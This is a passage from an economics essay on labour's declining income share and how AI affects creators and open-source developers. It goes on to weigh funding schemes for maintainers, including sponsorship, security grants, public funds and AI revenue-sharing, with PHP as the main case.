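Labour's share has been falling in the United States. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, down from the 53.8% that Fortune (2026) reported for the third quarter of 2025. Both were record lows at the time in a series that begins in 1947. A different measure from the Commerce Department, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half.

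These figures are poor evidence that AI is replacing workers. The decline began decades ago, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among its causes. AI can also lower labour's share without replacing anyone, by adding to profits. Nvidia's operating profit alone is now roughly 1% of American output. Some of the long decline may come from changes in accounting. In the discussion with Patel, Imas cited research that found no fall when the accounting rules stayed the same.

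David Autor and four co-authors offer another explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). The most productive firms in an industry tend to spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages, partly because they can set prices further above their costs. Suppose two firms each have half of a market, and one spends 70% of its income on labour and the other 40%. Labour's share is 55%. If the second firm's part of the market grows to 70%, labour's share falls to 49%, even if neither firm has replaced any workers with machines. Autor and his colleagues found that most of the American decline came from such shifts between firms, and that the decline was larger in industries where sales had become more concentrated.

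This explanation doesn't require an elasticity above 1. It also describes a risk that small producers already face, since superstar firms may take sales from them.

### Creators as workers and owners

A freelancer's income comes from both their work and what they own, but no record separates the two, so statisticians divide the income by convention. Suppose an illustrator works 2,000 hours a year and earns $60,000.

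| Convention | Labour income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Count only employees' pay as labour income | $0 | $60,000 |
| Divide it like the rest of the economy, with 60% for labour | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Credit each hour with an average employee's pay, here $45 | $90,000 | −$30,000 |

The Commerce Department's 49.6% excludes self-employed income, as the first row does, though official accounts list that income separately instead of calling it profit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the third method for its labour share. If AI competition cut the illustrator's income to $40,000, that method would still count $90,000 as labour income and record the whole loss as a fall in capital income. A collapse in freelancers' hourly pay could therefore leave the official labour share almost unchanged, or even raise it slightly.

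The choice affects the national figures too. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated that about a third of the fall in labor's measured share of income up to then came from understating what the self-employed earned from work.

Creators also own capital. Since 2013, American statisticians have counted long-lasting books, songs and films as investment. AI can change the value of these assets as well as the price of new work. Suppose an illustrator's stock pictures bring in $5,000 a year and a buyer would pay ten times that for the rights. If sales fall by 28%, as they did for artists without AI at the stock library, the collection's value falls by $14,000. A licence to train AI on the collection could make up some of the loss. Trammell includes copyrighted goods among the things that could stay scarce in an automated economy, but a copyright doesn't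 stop a new picture in a similar style from competing with the original.

An audience may keep its value better. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the independent publisher Ben Thompson argues that a chatbot gives each person a different answer, while a human writer or podcaster gives many people something in common to discuss. He admits this may be wishful thinking, since his income depends on it. Tailwind's experience is less encouraging, because its visitors came for information and left when an AI could supply it. A loyal audience is also hard to sell and usually stops paying when its creator stops working, whereas a song can earn royalties for decades after the songwriter retires.

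### Free software without computing power

Restrepo describes general AI as a recipe for turning computing power into work. Open licences and open weights can make the recipe free, but income in his model goes to the owners of the computing power. Competition would keep the price of a free model's output close to the cost of running it, as it already does among hosts of open-weight models. Someone who rents the hardware would therefore pay its owner almost everything they earn.

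Free software would still help people without capital by making what they buy cheaper. But they need some income to benefit from lower prices, and free software wouldn't provide it if their work were worth little.

At a return of 10% a year after depreciation, replacing a $50,000 income would take $500,000 of capital. A $2,000 graphics card would earn $200 a year. Trammell and Patel expect much higher returns in a fully automated economy, but even at 50% the card would earn only $1,000. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing power as a public resource and share out what it earns, or pay everyone a universal income. Either policy would give people without capital part of the gain, which a free licence can't do.

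## Schemes to pay open-source developers

Several schemes already try to pay people who give their software away, though nobody yet distributes the income of an automated economy. The schemes differ in who provides the money and how they choose which developers receive it.

### What users receive and what they give back

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), the economists Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate that rewriting every widely used open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the total would be $8.8 trillion if each company had to write its own version of everything it uses. According to The Decoder, the figures draw on two datasets, one covering open-source code inside companies' products and the other covering code on their websites. Tidelift notes that their estimate, like some earlier ones, starts from the size of the code.

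If a package that formats dates would cost $2,000 to write and 5,000 companies use it, it adds $2,000 to the estimated cost of writing all open-source software once, and $10 million to the $8.8 trillion estimate, which assumes every company writes its own. But without open source, few of those companies would write their own. Somebody would sell them one for perhaps $50 each, or $250,000 in total. The $8.8 trillion is therefore probably far more than users would lose if open source disappeared. Coding agents make the estimate even less realistic, because they have cut the cost of writing a small package to almost nothing. But the estimate also leaves out the cost of years of repairs after a package is written.

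According to the same paper, as quoted by Willison (2024), 5% of developers created 96% of the $8.8 trillion. A scheme that pays in proportion to use would therefore give most of its money to very few people.

The estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year comes from a survey by Hermansen, Crosby and colleagues (2024) for GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard University. According to the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, 159 respondents contributed $1.7 billion, which the researchers scaled up to all organisations active in open source. The average respondent contributed $10.7 million, but the Linux Foundation's *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* puts the median at only $520,600. A few very large contributors must account for most of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how typical they are. The *Opinionated summary of the 2024 Open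 Source Software Funding Report* also notes that organisations reported their own contributions, and that those that responded already cared about open source.

Employees' time makes up 86% of the contributions. The remaining 14%, about $1.1 billion a year, is money, which independent maintainers share with foundations and contractors.

### Voluntary sponsorship

GitHub Sponsors lets anyone pay a developer or project, once or monthly. Sponsors can stop at any time and keep using the software. The Open Source Pledge is meant to make payment a norm among companies. A company that joins promises to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer it employs. The software company that He and colleagues studied spent that much per developer on Claude Code in about ten weeks.

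Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors, launched the pledge in 2024. Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) reports that the company raised its own yearly contribution from $750,000 to $1 million. Nearly half of this money goes through thanks.dev, a service that works out which packages a company's software depends on and pays their maintainers. Foundations and similar organisations receive $305,000. Some well-known projects, such as the video software FFmpeg, receive $5,000 each, which would buy 100 hours of work at $50 an hour.

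Services like thanks.dev can pay only the maintainers of packages they detect. Sentry is working with researchers to find "phantom dependencies", components that a program uses indirectly and that the usual tools may miss. Hundreds of companies could depend on such a component without paying its maintainer.

PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites, shows how much sponsorship can raise for a very widely used project. The PHP Foundation (2025), a non-profit that pays developers to maintain the language, received $683,550 in 2024. That would be more than enough to pay two engineers at the salaries Tailwind Labs once advertised. The foundation's accounts on Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page showed total receipts of $2.88 million by April 2026, after more than four years of fundraising. About 40% came from three organisations: Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, the toolmaker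 JetBrains and a German government fund. Almost two thirds of the total came as one-off payments, which makes it risky to promise anyone a permanent job.

### Money for security work

Technology companies also pay for open-source security work. Alpha-Omega, a programme they fund through the Linux Foundation, gives grants to important projects. The foundation has announced $12.5 million in security grants, enough to employ about 83 engineers for a year at $150,000 each.

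The PHP Foundation (2026) reports that an Alpha-Omega grant paid for a full-time security engineer at PHP for six months, and that Drupal, a website system built on PHP, received a similar grant. The foundation later used part of its grant to hire the developer Daniel Scherzer for a short period. In *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, Barron (2026) explains that AI tools had brought an influx of reports and pull requests, many of them useful but not urgent, and someone had to work through them.

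AI companies also contribute tools and audits. Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, the security firm Calif began examining PHP in July 2026. Such audits make software safer but also create work. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says the security team disclosed 15 flaws between 1 July and 21 October and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every repair.

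An AI company that pays only for finding flaws leaves maintainers to cover the larger cost of fixing them. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, argues that funders should also pay for the expertise, testing and maintenance needed to fix what audits find. Even then, security grants do little for the maintainer of a popular package that rarely puts users at risk, such as a date formatter, because the grants pay for protecting users.

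### Public funding

The main weakness of sponsorship is that each company can leave others to pay. A government can avoid this because it collects taxes from all of them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on open-source software that much else depends on. Its fund had given the PHP Foundation $214,115 by April 2026. It also paid for PHP's first external security audit in years, which the French firm Quarkslab carried out in 2024. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the budget limited the auditors to the most critical components.

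Public funding also has a free-rider problem, since German taxpayers pay for repairs that protect websites everywhere. That is an argument for a larger fund that more countries pay into. In 2025 a study commissioned by GitHub proposed a European fund of at least €350 million over seven years. At €50 million a year, the fund would be much smaller than the $1.1 billion that organisations already give in cash, but it could support projects that no company has a reason to sponsor.

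Officials have to choose which projects to fund, and they can most easily justify spending on software that is plainly infrastructure, such as a programming language. A small drawing library probably doesn't meet that description, and someone who maintains one alone may not have time to apply for funding.

### A share of AI subscriptions

Koren and colleagues suggest that AI platforms share revenue with the packages their agents use, which would work much like Spotify's royalty pool. Suppose AI companies take $10 billion a year in subscriptions and set aside 1%, or $100 million, to divide among 100,000 packages according to use. If they passed the cost on, a $20 subscription would rise to about $20.20. The shares of use in the table are invented, but less concentrated than listening on streaming services.

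| Packages, ranked by use | Share of use | Payment to each | Payment to each, with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 60% | $1,200,000 | $200,000 |
| Next 950 | 30% | $31,600 | $84,200 |
| Other 99,000 | 10% | $101 | $101 |

For the top packages, the payment is slightly more than the roughly $1 million a year that Tailwind Labs got from sponsors before its layoffs. Whether that much would keep a project going depends on how much money its users brought in before AI, as in Koren and colleagues' model. For 99% of packages, the payment is about two hours' wages.

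Some of the largest payments would also go to companies such as Vercel, which would receive money for Next.js but needs it less than a volunteer does. The last column shows the payments if each is capped at $200,000 and the excess goes to the next 950 packages. Each of those packages would then receive enough for a person to live on in many countries. However, a cap would also encourage the owners of a popular package to split it into six so that they could collect more money.

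Counting use is harder than dividing the money. The simplest measure is downloads, but anyone can write a script that downloads a package all day. If agents installed packages 100 billion times a year, each installation would earn a tenth of a cent, so ten million false ones would earn $10,000 at almost no cost. Bots defraud the music services in the same way.

AI companies could instead divide each subscriber's contribution among the packages that subscriber's agents used. A $20 subscription contributes 20 cents, so a fraudster who opened an account to favour one package would spend $20 to collect 20 cents. This removes most of the profit from false use. But only the AI companies hold the usage records, so maintainers would have to trust them or pay an auditor.

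Another advantage of a fixed 1% is that an AI company pays the same whether its agent uses a package or writes its own code. If the company paid a fee for each package used, it would save money whenever the agent wrote its own code.

Many people would still receive nothing. An agent rarely needs to install PHP or curl, because the server usually has them already. Packages often depend on other packages, whose maintainers would get paid only if the rules gave them a share. People who write documentation or review other people's changes have no package of their own. The scheme also wouldn't pay for code that a model learned from and then rewrote.

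A small fund already distributes money to PHP packages according to use. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, measures use by combining each package's downloads with the number of projects that use it, and pays out in months when the fund holds at least $1,000. In February 2026 it allocated $1,200 to 24 projects, or $50 each. According to Ecosyste.ms, two of them had each passed a billion downloads. The method works well enough, but the fund depends on donations, and only ten donors have contributed. A share of AI revenue would solve that problem if AI companies agreed to pay it or a law required them to.

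### Attention after the PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released patches for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. Government websites across Europe went offline as their operators hurried to install the patches. A developer paid by the foundation had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found in the German-funded audit.

The security team then drafted several fixes, each risking breaking something else, and couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. Money alone might not have prevented the delay, because the team needed a consensus and more engineers could have meant more disagreement. But once outside researchers showed in August how dangerous the flaw was, the foundation could put several people on it full time,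 which it says would have been impossible without its funding.

Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, called on corporations to contribute both money and people. The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that she was its only full-time employee, alongside 14 mostly part-time contractors (The Express Tribune, *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed changes as a year earlier, without a matching increase in reviewers.

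There is much less sign of new money. A day after the repairs, Sentry announced funding that included $45,000 for the PHP Foundation, but this was the company's regular yearly contribution and marked the pledge's second anniversary. The Ecosyste.ms fund for PHP packages had received $1,301.83 in total before August, and had received nothing more when it skipped its November payment for lack of money. On 25 November, five weeks after the emergency, the PHP Architect podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* was still explaining how to persuade employers to give.

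Five weeks is a short time for a company to change its budget, and some companies may have donated without announcing it. But PHP had a well-known foundation, public accounts and a week of alarming news coverage. Those are about the best conditions a fundraiser could hope for, so a maintainer whose package fails without publicity can expect to raise less.

### Whether pay discourages volunteers

Some people object to all these schemes because many maintainers work for pleasure or out of a sense of duty, and payment could weaken both motives. In a small 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles. Afterwards, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. A volunteer who sees a colleague receive $50 an hour may also wonder why they do the same work for nothing. If the money later stops, the project could have fewer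 people willing to work on it than before the payments began.

Projects seem most at risk of attracting careless work from strangers when they pay for each contribution, as curl and ESLint did, though ESLint's payments brought some contributors back. Paying a known person for their time gives strangers no reason to send such work.

Unpaid work can also destroy motivation, especially when AI adds reviewing that nobody volunteered for. The PHP Foundation hired Scherzer to relieve its maintainers of some of this work. Volunteers still serve on the security team alongside developers whom the foundation pays. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team runs separately from the foundation, which should make it harder for a sponsor to buy influence over which flaws the team fixes first. Some volunteers may still have lost interest, but nobody has counted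 those who left.

Ecosyste.ms sends money only to projects that choose to receive it. Of the 24 projects it selected in February, 21 have received their $50.
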